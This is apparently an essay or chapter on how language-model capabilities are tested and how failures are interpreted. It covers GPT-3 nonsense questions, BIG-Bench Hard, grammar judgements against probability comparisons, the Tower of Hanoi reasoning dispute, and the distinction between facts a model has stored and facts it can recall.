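GPT-3's probabilities were also more evenly split between replies than these results suggest. With Cammarata's shorter prompt, the most likely first token in reply to "How many bonks are in a quoit?" was "yo", at only 36%. The second most likely, at 17.5%, led to the answer that a quoit has two bonks. GPT-3 would reject this question every time at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 it would start its reply with "yo" only about a third of the time.

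### Hits and false alarms

Rejecting a nonsense question is a *hit*, and rejecting a sensible one is a *false alarm*. A prompt that made GPT-3 answer "yo be real" to everything would give a hit rate of 100%, so the hit rate alone doesn't show whether GPT-3 can tell nonsense from sensible questions. In the larger test, GPT-3 had a hit rate of 93% and a false alarm rate of 19% (it rejected 7 of 36 sensible questions).

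The false alarm rate depends heavily on which sensible questions the tester chooses. Five of the seven false alarms were questions that GPT-3 could not have answered, such as what Larry Page's Gmail password is, and "yo be real" is an acceptable reply to that. But GPT-3 also rejected six of eight other sensible questions, not among the 36, that resembled the nonsense in the prompt. For example, the prompt included a question about where rocks learn to play the piano, and GPT-3 rejected "Where do people learn to play piano?"

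The argument started again in 2022, when Douglas Hofstadter wrote in *The Economist* about GPT-3's answers to another set of nonsense questions. In *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a LessWrong forum user named rictic replied that GPT-3 could often spot the nonsense if the prompt told it to answer nonsense with "yo be real". Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that GPT-3 was instead separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. To check, Davis (2022) asked it unusual questions that were nearly all meaningful. His prompt also allowed a third reply, "I don't know", because people sometimes say things like "yo be real" when they just don't know the answer.

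GPT-3 gave three false alarms in roughly two dozen meaningful questions. One was on the question of whether there are any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand. It also answered "I don't know" to nine questions that Davis thought answerable, five of them quite easy, such as whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. When it gave an answer, it was right five times and wrong twice. Davis concluded that GPT-3 did better than chance but was "certainly not reliable". Because he asked almost no nonsense questions, his experiment gives useful information about false alarms but very little about hits.

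The new prompt also made the task easier. A commenter on rictic's post guessed that perhaps one in 10,000 questions in the text GPT-3 learned from is nonsense, and that announcing some nonsense raises the expected share to something like a third. To become 80% sure that a question is nonsense, a reader starting from one in 10,000 needs evidence that multiplies the odds by about 40,000, while a reader starting from a third needs evidence that multiplies them by only 8. A simple trick might then be enough, such as noticing that "Hawaii" and "seventeen" seldom occur together.

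The "yo be real" prompt replaced Lacker's test with an easier one, though it did not give away the answers to the new questions. Lacker tested whether GPT-3 would object to nonsense without any warning, and it failed. Cammarata tested whether it could sort sensible questions from nonsense after a warning, and it did fairly well. An exam candidate who has never met a trick question might do the same.

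### What sampling can prove

The writer Gwern Branwen, who had found better prompts for many of GPT-3's supposed failures, concluded from them in 2020 that sampling can prove that a model knows something but not that it doesn't. He thought the test should be whether *any* prompt works, so a failure may be the tester's fault.

Much of this is right. There are usually far more wrong answers than right ones, so a correct answer to a hard question is unlikely to be luck, whereas a wrong answer could come from a bad prompt, too few examples or unsuitable sampling. The problem is especially bad at temperature 0, where repeating the same test adds no evidence. A commenter on *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* pointed out that GPT-3 can then give the same wrong answer every time, even if ranking several answers generated at a higher temperature would nearly always find the right one.

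But both halves of the principle are too strong. A success can come from luck or from an answer contained in the prompt, and failures can be good evidence of absence without proving it. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI tests, describes a model from educational testing in which every question has its own slip rate and guess rate. In such a model, the update formula for a failed test applies to machines as well as students.

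Suppose there is a 50% chance that a language model can do some task. If it can, each reasonable prompt has a 30% chance of getting it to succeed, and if it can't, no prompt works. One failure lowers the probability that the model can do the task to 41%. Ten failures with quite different prompts could lower it to about 3%, but ten rewordings of one flawed prompt may leave it close to 41%, because the failures may all have the same cause.

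Another commenter on rictic's post found that GPT-3 called some good questions nonsense or answered them too confidently. In 2022, Branwen reran the questions, generating 20 answers to each and keeping the best-scoring one. Most of the answers improved, but GPT-3 now rejected the question of whether ten elephants fit in a Tesla, and it still gave the wrong names for Warren Harding's great-grandparents. GPT-3 might have learned the names and needed a better prompt to produce them, but the 20 extra attempts made that less likely.

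### BIG-Bench Hard

The best-known support for Branwen's principle came from BIG-Bench, a benchmark of more than 200 tasks for language models. In 2022, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues selected 23 tasks on which no reported model had beaten the average human rater, and called them BIG-Bench Hard. Earlier prompts had shown models a few solved examples and asked for the answer straight away. Suzgun and colleagues included written reasoning in the examples, a technique called *chain-of-thought prompting*, so that the models produced intermediate text, or *thinking*, before their answers.

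The models received no further training. With the new prompts, Google's PaLM beat the average human rater on 10 of the 23 tasks, and OpenAI's Codex did so on 17, according to *Reactor Mk.1 performances* (2024). One task, Web of Lies, involves working out who is telling the truth when people make claims about each other's honesty. Models of every size scored 50%, the chance level, when they answered directly. When they wrote out their thinking, accuracy rose with size from about 45% to nearly 100%. Anyone who looked only at the direct answers would have concluded that larger models were no better at the task.

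Three worked examples could not contain the answers to the 200 or so other questions in a task, but they could have taught the models a method. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023) tested this by giving Codex examples with bad reasoning and correct final answers. In one example, the reasoning was that if tomorrow is 11/12/2019, then today is 11/12/2018. On average, Codex did almost as well with these examples as with valid ones, and better than when it answered directly. Schaeffer and colleagues also found mistakes in at least three of the original prompts, one of which gave 123 as the product of −61 and −3.

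Codex is unlikely to have learned to do date arithmetic from an example that gets it wrong. The examples probably prompted it to use something it had already learned, and let it write out intermediate steps. But some of the bad examples contained useful instructions, such as to evaluate expressions inside brackets first, so they may have supplied part of the method. Schaeffer and colleagues doubt that the improvement came from logical reasoning. The experiment is better evidence that the prompts didn't teach valid reasoning than it is for any particular explanation of the improvement.

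BIG-Bench Hard is now mainly of historical interest. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) reports that by early 2025 the best models scored above 90% on the older benchmark, and developers had stopped including it in their reports. The paper also found that some of the tasks were easier to pass than they looked. Eight of the 23 had only two possible answers, and in a task about recognising shapes from drawing commands, three line commands always meant a triangle. On the paper's harder replacement, released in February 2025, the best reasoning model scored 44.8%, using an average that gives extra weight to a model's worst tasks. Later models' high scores on the old benchmark do not show that PaLM had the same abilities in 2022, because they are different models with different training.

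### Which prompts count?

If one successful prompt is enough, it matters which prompts a tester may use. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) describe an "orthodox analysis" that they think most machine-learning researchers implicitly accept. On this view, a model can do something if it does it reliably under *some* conditions. The conditions include the prompt and the sampling settings.

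Their objection is that a model can succeed without using the ability in question. If a user writes, "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" and the model outputs 57, the answer is correct, but nobody would take it as evidence that the model can add. The same is true if the user asks for a random number between 50 and 60 whatever the question, and the model happens to output 57.

A defender of the orthodox analysis could reply that these prompts do not work *reliably*, since "output 57" gives the wrong answer to 23 + 35. But Harding and Sharadin allow a prompting strategy to be any rule for turning questions into prompts. One such rule is to work out the answer first and then tell the model to output it. With this rule, a model that could only copy numbers would get every sum right, so it would count as able to add.

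Memorisation causes the same problem. Harding and Sharadin imagine Kevin, who correctly separates Ming vases from forgeries because he has already seen each one with its label. He can recognise those vases, but he may not be able to detect a new forgery.

Their solution is a version of the conditional analysis of human ability, on which people can do what they would do if they tried. A model has an ability, they say, if there are some conditions in which it reliably succeeds when it "tries". They do not mean that the model has intentions or makes an effort. A model tries to add if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at adding. They suggest a test for this with two conditions:

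1. The output changes when the tester changes something that matters to the task, such as replacing 23 with 24.
2. The output stays the same when the tester changes something that does not matter, such as replacing "+" with "plus".

A model told to output 57 fails the first condition, because it also outputs 57 for 24 + 34. A model told to choose a random number will usually fail the second, because its answer may change when only the wording changes. Trying does not require success, since a model that always gave a sum one too high would pass both conditions and still get every question wrong.

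The tester asks a model many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs where the model was not trying, and checks how often the rest are correct. If the model reliably succeeds under at least one set of conditions, it has the ability. Harding and Sharadin use this method to separate two effects of prompts. Solved examples mostly get a model to try the intended task, while chain-of-thought prompting makes it more likely to succeed when it tries. This distinction seems useful, and it fits both Cammarata's prompt and the results on BIG-Bench Hard reasonably well.

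### Was GPT-3 trying to recognise nonsense?

With Lacker's prompt, GPT-3 apparently was not trying to tell nonsense questions from sensible ones. It objected neither when asked how many eyes the sun has, which is nonsense, nor when asked how many eyes a spider has, which is sensible. Its answer changed from one eye to eight, which would count as trying on a literal reading of the first condition. But the relevant output for this task must be whether GPT-3 accepts or rejects the question, and that did not change. Harding and Sharadin's procedure would therefore discard Lacker's results instead of counting them as failures, which agrees with what Cammarata thought had gone wrong.

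However, a model that could not tell which questions were nonsense could produce the same transcript. When a model adds badly, its wrong answers still change with the numbers, so a tester can see that it is attempting the task. But a model that cannot detect nonsense at all will make the same decisions whether or not a question makes sense, and will look as if it never attempted the task. For tasks like this, the ability consists mostly of responding to the right changes, so the procedure risks discarding failures that should count against the model.

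Harding and Sharadin partly anticipate this. They warn against drawing conclusions when a model tries on only a few questions, and suggest examining its internal states in such cases. They also concede that no behavioural test can distinguish two abilities that always produce the same outputs, and that for some tasks, such as translation, every change to the input may matter.

With the "yo be real" prompt, GPT-3 came closer to passing. It correctly rejected the question about a foot's eyes and answered the one about a chicken's. But it rejected "Where do I learn to play piano?" and answered "How do I learn to play piano?" with "Practice." Both questions make sense, so the change of wording should not have changed its decision.

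Davis's explanation, that GPT-3 was rejecting unusual questions, also fits many of the results. The three false alarms he found were all unusual questions. The one nonsense question that GPT-3 missed in the larger test was "How do I calculate the volume of a square?", which sounds like a common student question. But GPT-3 accepted all six questions about physical impossibilities, including whether a human can swallow an elephant whole, which people rarely ask. GPT-3's answers probably depended on both how familiar a question sounded and whether its parts made sense together.

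Models that never try pose a further problem. Suppose a developer trained a model so thoroughly that no prompt ever got it to attempt hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but Harding and Sharadin accept that we would want to say it had lost the ability. The man who cannot bring himself to take a red sweet raises the same problem. Harding and Sharadin suggest also requiring that the attempt be available to the model, where an action is available to the extent that the model is likely to produce it. By that standard, objecting to nonsense was barely available to GPT-3 with Lacker's prompt and easily available with Cammarata's, so the tester still has to decide which prompts count.

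### Abilities that come in degrees

Harding and Sharadin's analysis gives a yes-or-no answer, and the result for GPT-3 depends on what counts as "reliably". *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes between abilities that are absent, partially present and robustly present. The ability to recognise nonsense seems to have been partially present in GPT-3. The paper also mentions a definition based on internal computations, under which a model would be able to add if it contained any circuit that can perform addition, even one that is never active. A model could then have an ability that no prompt would bring out, and a tester would have to look inside the model to find it.

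Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, go further and treat abilities as graded dispositions, like the fragility of glass. Engineers measure fragility by varying the force and recording how the chance of breaking changes, not by looking for one blow that breaks the glass. The argument counts against any method that looks only for the best conditions, though Voudouris and colleagues do not criticise Harding and Sharadin's analysis directly. They object that elicitation, as safety testers practise it, samples behaviour from a small and specially chosen set of situations, and so does not measure a disposition.

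They also criticize average scores. They imagine measuring the temperature of tea by dipping in objects such as a piece of chocolate and two people's hands, then counting how many melt or flinch. If five out of eight react, the tea has a temperature of "62.5%". That number goes up when the tea is hotter, but it also depends on the arbitrary choice of objects. GPT-3's 19% false alarm rate has the same weakness, because it would have been lower with fewer questions about passwords and higher with more about pianos.

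Voudouris and colleagues also distinguish *capabilities*, seen in how behaviour varies with a task's difficulty, from *propensities*, seen in how it varies with incentives. Telling GPT-3 that it may say "yo be real" seems to change the incentive, since the questions stay the same. If the commenter on rictic's post is right, it also makes nonsense easier to detect, and so changes the difficulty as well.

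Their method requires testers to say in advance what should make a task harder, measure it independently of the model's results, and then vary it. For the nonsense questions, a tester could rate how often people ask questions like each one, and have other people judge whether it makes sense. The test would need both common and rare questions of each kind, sensible and nonsensical, including common-sounding nonsense like the volume of a square and rare but sensible questions like the one about Dutch paintings. If GPT-3 rejected rare questions equally often whether or not they made sense, Davis's explanation would be right. If it rejected nonsense more often than equally rare sensible questions, it would have some ability to recognise nonsense, and the size of the difference would show how much.

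## Grammar judgements and the Tower of Hanoi: failures blamed on the form of the test

The "yo be real" prompt required GPT-3 to judge a piece of language as well as continue it. In 2023, linguists asked language models to judge whether sentences were grammatical. Vittoria Dentella and colleagues asked GPT-3 about rare constructions and concluded from its answers that it did not properly understand even common words. Roni Katzir asked ChatGPT which of two sentences was better formed, and used its mistakes to argue that language models are poor theories of human linguistic knowledge.

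Both arguments assume that if a model has learned a rule of grammar, it can also answer questions about grammar. That isn't true of people. A four-year-old may speak in nearly perfect sentences but not understand what an adult means by "Is this a good sentence of English?"

### Comparing probabilities instead of asking

Another test leaves out the question. Multiplying a model's probabilities for successive tokens gives the probability of a whole sentence. A tester can take a *minimal pair*, two sentences that differ in one feature, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and check to which the model assigns the higher probability. Suppose that after "Every child" the model gives "has" a probability of 4% and "have" 0.1%, and that "studied" is equally likely after either. The grammatical sentence is then 40 times as probable, and the model passes.

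Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two kinds of test on six models. Three were versions of Google's Flan-T5, ranging from 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three came from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. For grammar, they used 735 minimal pairs. They compared the probabilities of the two sentences in each pair, and they also asked the models about the sentences in three different wordings, first one sentence at a time and then both together. Comparing probabilities nearly always gave the best results. Questions that showed both sentences together worked better than those that showed one at a time, at least for models that did better than chance.

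The clearest evidence comes from a simpler task, predicting the last word of a sentence. The probability a model assigns to "wings" after "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large" is its prediction, so the direct test measures the prediction itself. When Hu and Levy asked the models which word was most likely to come next, the answers matched these predictions imperfectly. Across their tasks, the match generally got worse as the question became less like continuing a text. Memorised sentences are unlikely to explain the result, since 222 of the 606 items came from news articles published after the models' training.

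Katzir had denied that models can slip. People recover from grammatical mistakes when they have more time, but a model's output follows from its weights and the text before it, so "further time and resources are of no use". On this view, every failure is a failure of competence. But a pocket calculator's output also follows from its construction, and a stuck 7 key doesn't mean that it can't add. Hu and Levy's models did better when judged by their probabilities than by their answers, even though the weights were the same, so some of the wrong answers must have had a cause other than a missing rule. Extra time also helps when a model can use it to think, as on BIG-Bench Hard.

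Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, predicted that the added demands of a test would hurt weak models more than strong ones, much as they hurt younger children more than older ones. They tested openly available models of different sizes and at different stages of training. For grammar, they used 650 minimal pairs from one standard collection, plus pairs based on Dentella's materials. Models scored lower when they were asked for a judgement than when the probabilities they gave to the sentences in each pair were compared. The gap was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training.

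They found the same pattern when they compared writing an answer with choosing one. In one problem, the model has to work out the price of a coat that is $10 cheaper than a chair, when buying both comes to $13. The tempting answer is $3, but the right one is $1.50. The tester can have the model write its answer or check whether it gives $1.50 a higher probability than $3. The raw scores can mislead because a model that guessed blindly would choose the right option about half the time but almost never write it, producing a gap of nearly 50 points without any hidden ability. This gap would also shrink as models improved. The grammar comparison is better evidence because a blind guess has a 50% chance of being right in both formats.

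### Do the probabilities measure grammar?

A sentence can be improbable because it is ungrammatical, but also because it is long, odd or full of rare words. Minimal pairs remove most of these differences, but *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) objects that it is unclear whether the remaining difference reflects grammar or mere likelihood. A program that only counts pairs of neighbouring words would also give "child has" a higher probability than "child have".

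One answer is to test models on sentences for which the two explanations predict different results. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the noun next to the verb is singular, and "cabinet is" is presumably more common than "cabinet are". A model that prefers "are" must be using "keys". Other researchers look for grammar in a model's internal states. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses ordinary sentences and copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled, and argues that these states may encode grammaticality separately from probability. A classifier trained on such states needs a control, because it could be detecting the sentence's probability instead.

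Controls for question formats have also improved. Models often favour an option because of its position, so a model that always answers "1" would score 100% if the good sentence always came first. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) therefore presents every pair in both orders and reports how consistent the choices are. A model that always answers "1" then scores 50% and never picks the same sentence in both orders. A model that answers at random also scores 50%, but picks the same sentence about half the time. Hu and Levy also used both orders, but they averaged the results, and these two models would have the same average.

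Probabilities can also be biased. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) used them to test whether models keep track of what a character in a story believes. One character puts an object somewhere, and another moves it while the first is either watching or away. They then compared the probabilities of the two locations as endings for "John thinks the wine is in the..." or "John goes to get the wine from the...". Across 17 models and 192 versions of the stories, "thinks" made the models more accurate when the first character had missed the move and less accurate when the character had seen it.

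The likely reason is that people tend to write "thinks" when a belief may be mistaken, and models learned to expect a mistake after it. The true-belief stories revealed this habit, which would have looked like an understanding of false beliefs if the test had used only false-belief stories. Kouwenhoven and colleagues also found a pattern in a model's internal states that corresponds to "think", and could change the model's answers by adjusting it. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) cites the study to show that a model unable to answer in the required format may still reveal an ability through its probabilities. That is possible, but a format with fewer demands can still have a high guess rate.

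### The Tower of Hanoi

A more public argument about test formats began in June 2025, when a team at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They tested *reasoning models*, which developers train to produce long thinking before they answer, on four puzzles that they could make steadily longer. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of disks sits on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom, and the solver has to move the stack to the third peg one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

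To move *n* disks, the solver moves the *n* − 1 smaller ones out of the way, moves the largest, and puts the smaller ones back on top of it. If M(*n*) is the number of moves, then M(*n*) = 2M(*n* − 1) + 1, which gives 2ⁿ − 1. Three disks take 7 moves, 10 disks take 1,023 and 15 disks take 32,767. The method stays the same, but each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the lists. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks. The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and then fell to about zero. Near that point they also produced less thinking, although most were well below their 64,000-token limit. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models do not develop reasoning that generalises beyond a certain complexity.

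Lawsen (2025) blamed the test in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply drafted largely by the language model Claude Opus. The objection to the river-crossing puzzle was decisive. Pairs of actors and agents must cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. The crossing is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Every solver fails such an item, so the failures provide no evidence about ability.

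Lawsen's objection about length was weaker. At about 10 tokens per move, a list of moves takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, which is over the limit. But a list for eight disks takes only about 2,600. Lawsen conceded that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggested that models were cutting their answers short. One model had written "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". If that were the usual reason, the failed lists would be correct up to where they stopped. But in a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues reported that the first wrong move with eight disks came at around move 40 of 255. They also dropped the towers of more than 12 disks and the crossings with six or more pairs.

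Lawsen also asked several models to write a program in the language Lua that would print the solution for 15 disks. They did so with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give a firm figure.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro without these faults. They asked for the Hanoi solution a few moves at a time, so that no single answer was long, and the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. It did far better on solvable river crossings, including one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. But a boat for four makes the puzzle much easier, so that success is less of a reversal than it sounds. The model did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, which are among the sizes that the Apple team kept.

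### A collapse without a change in ability

Accuracy can drop suddenly without a sudden loss of ability. In one of the Apple team's additional tests, DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of the eight-disk puzzles. If its errors were independent, it got about one move in 150 wrong. At that rate, it would solve 43% of puzzles with seven disks, 3% with nine and 0.1% with ten. Its accuracy did in fact collapse at nine disks. Asking for a few moves at a time would not change these figures, because the whole solution still fails if any move is wrong.

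Accuracy can fall abruptly as disks are added whether a model follows an algorithm or matches patterns. If each step is right with probability *p*, the chance of a complete solution is *p* raised to the number of moves, which drops sharply as disks are added. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) give this formula in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* but miss its implication, proposing that accuracy should decline gradually if models really follow an algorithm and abruptly if they match patterns.

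Independent slips cannot be the whole explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12, although the method is the same. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that a formula based on independent errors fits badly. They suggest that small inaccuracies build up in the part of a model that selects which earlier tokens to use, and that the output goes wrong once the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two parameters, a noise rate *r* and the number of directions an error can take. With two directions, it reduces to

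accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(*r·c*²))

where *c* is the length of the task. Suppose accuracy is 95% at some length. Doubling the length lowers it to 53%, and doubling it again lowers it to 17%. Independent errors would have lowered it only to 90% and 81%. In the Tower of Hanoi, one more disk is enough to double the length.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with 200,000 prompts on eight repetitive tasks. It fitted many of them well, deviated in some cases and failed completely in one. They offer the formula as an alternative to the idea that reasoning collapses. Because it has two adjustable parameters for each model and prompt, and other falling curves might fit too, a good fit is only moderate evidence for the mechanism. It is better evidence that one gradual process can produce both success on short puzzles and failure on long ones.

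The models that the Apple team tested also mostly failed on two short puzzles, a river crossing with three pairs that takes 11 moves and a checker-jumping puzzle that takes 24. Slips would have to be very frequent to add up to failure in so few moves, so these failures are probably the best remaining evidence for the team's conclusion about those models.

Newer models have produced mixed results. Utsho and colleagues tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine puzzles and found that accuracy still fell sharply, often by more than 50%. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro succeeds at block-stacking, another of the Apple team's puzzle types, even in a disguised version. Developers have since released stronger models, so neither result shows the limits of current models.

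### Does writing a program test the same ability?

Shojaee and colleagues excluded programs on purpose, because standard code for these puzzles probably appears in the models' training data and a model could reproduce it without working anything out. They compare objections to this choice to a student complaining in a calculus exam that software could do the integration. The teacher already has the answer and wants to find out whether the student understands the method.

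The comparison works less well for the Tower of Hanoi. A student who wrote a correct program for any number of disks, and then made a mistake on move 40 of a handwritten list, would have shown that they knew the method. A teacher who wanted to test understanding would probably prefer the program. The list tests whether the student can carry out a simple procedure hundreds of times without losing track of the disks. Both abilities could reasonably count as reasoning, and much of the dispute comes from using the same word for both.

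If the models already knew the method but made mistakes carrying it out, that would also explain why giving them the method did not help. The Apple team found this result surprising, because following a procedure should be easier than discovering one. The team replied that the method did not help with the checker puzzle either, where models are less likely to have memorised a solution. That makes familiarity a less likely explanation, but it still suggests trouble with execution.

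Separating the two abilities takes further tests. *LEAD* (2026) describes one that supplies the best strategy and asks for the position of the disks after every move, so that the tester can distinguish choosing a wrong move from losing track of the disks. In one condition, the model is given only the current position and makes a single move, so earlier text can't affect its answer. A tester could check whether a program shows understanding by changing the puzzle so that remembered textbook code would give wrong answers, for example by starting from a jumbled position or forbidding direct moves between two of the pegs.

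### Three kinds of auxiliary factor

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, warn against assuming that a model's failure always shows a lack of competence, which they call *auxiliary oversight*. They distinguish three kinds of factor that can make a competent model fail:

- *Auxiliary task demands* include having to answer a question about grammar.
- *Test-time computational bottlenecks* limit how much computation a model can do before it answers. One experimental model can repeat its internal processing a variable number of times. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars "because the ___ were too big". With few repetitions it preferred "jars", and with more it preferred "glow sticks".
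- *Mechanistic interference* occurs when one process in a model disrupts another. Some small models learn a general method for a type of addition but keep giving wrong answers on new sums until further training removes their memorised answers.

A task demand must lower performance and be conceptually independent of the competence that the test is supposed to measure. The question about grammar meets both conditions, since tracking grammar does not require talking about it. Listing 1,023 moves clearly lowers performance, but it is independent only of knowing the method, not of the ability to carry out a long procedure, since listing the moves is carrying out the procedure.

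| Failure | Suggested obstacle | Kind | Does the obstacle explain the failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers about grammar | Having to answer a question | Task demand | Often, especially in smaller models |
| Wrong location after "thinks" in true-belief stories | A habit of expecting a mistake | Plausibly interference | Partly, since adjusting internal states changes the answers |
| Hanoi with 13 or more disks | Output limit | Bottleneck | Yes, with a limit of 64,000 tokens |
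| Hanoi with 8 to 10 disks | Output limit | Bottleneck | No, because the lists fit and go wrong early |
| River crossing with six or more pairs, boat for three | No solution exists | None of the three | Yes, for any solver |

A test's demands can also differ between the groups being compared. Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at making verbs agree with their subjects across nested clauses. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, but the models had not. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples, they did as well as people or better.

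### When an excuse can be tested

Larsen complained that people who claim conservation tasks mask a competence can always blame some other factor for a failure. The complaint applies to language models too, and it is justified against anyone who says only that a better prompt might exist.

A good excuse for a failed test identifies the obstacle, predicts a result that would be surprising without it, and is checked with a control that could have contradicted it. Hu and Frank identified the demand of answering a question as the obstacle and predicted that it would lower small models' scores more than large models' scores. Their prediction would have failed if the scores of large and small models had fallen equally. They also gave both test formats the same chance level and presented each pair in both orders.

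Lawsen's output limit was also a specific, testable excuse. It predicted success with up to 12 disks, but the models failed at eight. The suggestion that models stop early predicted correct but incomplete lists, but the simulator found wrong moves. Raju and Netrapalli handled the failure of their formula better. They identified another effect that could explain the failure, built a modified problem in which that effect would not matter, and found that the formula worked there.

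Researchers can also check the easier test by giving it to a model that should fail it. If a model trained on text with its words in random order still gave grammatical sentences the higher probability, the test would be measuring something other than grammar, such as how common each word is. Millière and Rathkopf think the most direct check is to look inside the model for whatever is causing the failure. They add that finding information in a model's internal states is not enough, because the model may not use it.

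Testing an excuse for a failure can produce evidence against the claim of competence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability, and a defender says that an obstacle makes competent models fail 90% of the time. If models without the ability always fail, a failure lowers the estimate only to 47%. Suppose the defender also says that competent models would fail just 10% of the time without the obstacle. If the tester removes it and the model fails again, the estimate drops to 8%. A defender who won't say how much removing the obstacle should help can keep the estimate near 47% after the second failure, but then the second test didn't test the claim.

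## Facts that language models store but fail to recall

A question such as "Where did Oasis play their first show?" has hardly any auxiliary demands. The answer is the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester, and giving it takes no grammatical terms and no long list of moves. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) argue that when one of the strongest language models gets such a question wrong, it has usually stored the fact but cannot retrieve it. They compare such a fact to a lost key, and a fact that the model never stored to an empty shelf.

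To tell these apart, they built a benchmark called WikiProfile from 2,150 facts in the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, which developers very probably use in training. Each fact connects two things, such as Oasis and the Boardwalk, and comes with ten questions:

- Two questions restore the source text. In one, the model continues the Wikipedia passage from just before the words "the Boardwalk". In the other, it reads the same passage with a question in place of the unfinished last sentence.
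- Four questions come without the passage. Two are *direct* questions, which ask for the thing that the passage mentions second (where did Oasis first play?). Two are *reverse* questions, which ask for the thing that it mentions first (which band first played at the Boardwalk?). Each pair has one wording close to Wikipedia's and one that is more conversational.
- Four questions are multiple-choice versions of the direct and reverse ones.

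Thirteen models answered each question eight times with thinking and eight times without. One of them, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, also graded the roughly 4.5 million answers. A model passes a question if more than half of its gradable answers are correct. A fact is *encoded* if the model, without thinking, passes at least one of the two questions that include the passage. The passage is a cue, like Tulving and Pearlstone's category names. To *know* a fact, in Calderon and colleagues' sense, the model must pass all four questions that don't include the passage.

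Each fact then has one of five profiles. The table shows what each profile means for the Oasis example and gives the share of facts with that profile for four models. GPT-5 is from OpenAI and the others are from Google. The two Gemma models have 27 billion and 1 billion parameters.

| Profile | What the model does with the Oasis fact | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
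| Direct recall | Passes with the passage, and passes all four questions without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| Recall with thinking | Passes with the passage, but passes all four questions only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Recall failure | Passes with the passage, but fails at least one of the four even with thinking | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| Inference without encoding | Fails with the passage, but passes all four questions with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
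| Encoding failure | Fails with the passage, and fails at least one of the four even with thinking | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% | 85.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95%. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall about 26% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 about 34%. So when GPT-5 fails at least one of the four questions about a fact without thinking, there is an 88% chance that it has encoded the fact. If it also fails with thinking, the chance drops to 75%. For Gemma 3 1B, the chance after a failure without thinking is only 14%, so its failures usually mean that it hasn't encoded the fact.

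Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points. They conclude that the main problem with rare facts is now recall. Recall does cause more of the errors, but rarity had a larger relative effect on encoding. Rare facts were 11 times as likely as popular ones not to be encoded (5.5% against 0.5%), and only about 2.4 times as likely not to be directly recalled once encoded. Rarity therefore still affects what a model learns, although few facts in this benchmark are rare enough for it to matter much.

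### The reversal curse

Twelve of the thirteen models also did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) had found a more extreme form of this effect in *The Reversal Curse*. GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name her son when asked about her. When they asked it about the parents of 1,000 celebrities, it named a parent 79% of the time. When they asked it for the children of the parents it had named, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success.

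People write far more about Tom Cruise than about his mother, so the order of the names may not be the only cause. Berglund and colleagues avoided this problem by training GPT-3 further on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. They then gave it descriptions and asked for the names. GPT-3 was right 96.7% of the time when the description had come first in the training sentences. When the name had come first, it was never right, and it gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one. Models could evidently reverse a fact when it was in the prompt.

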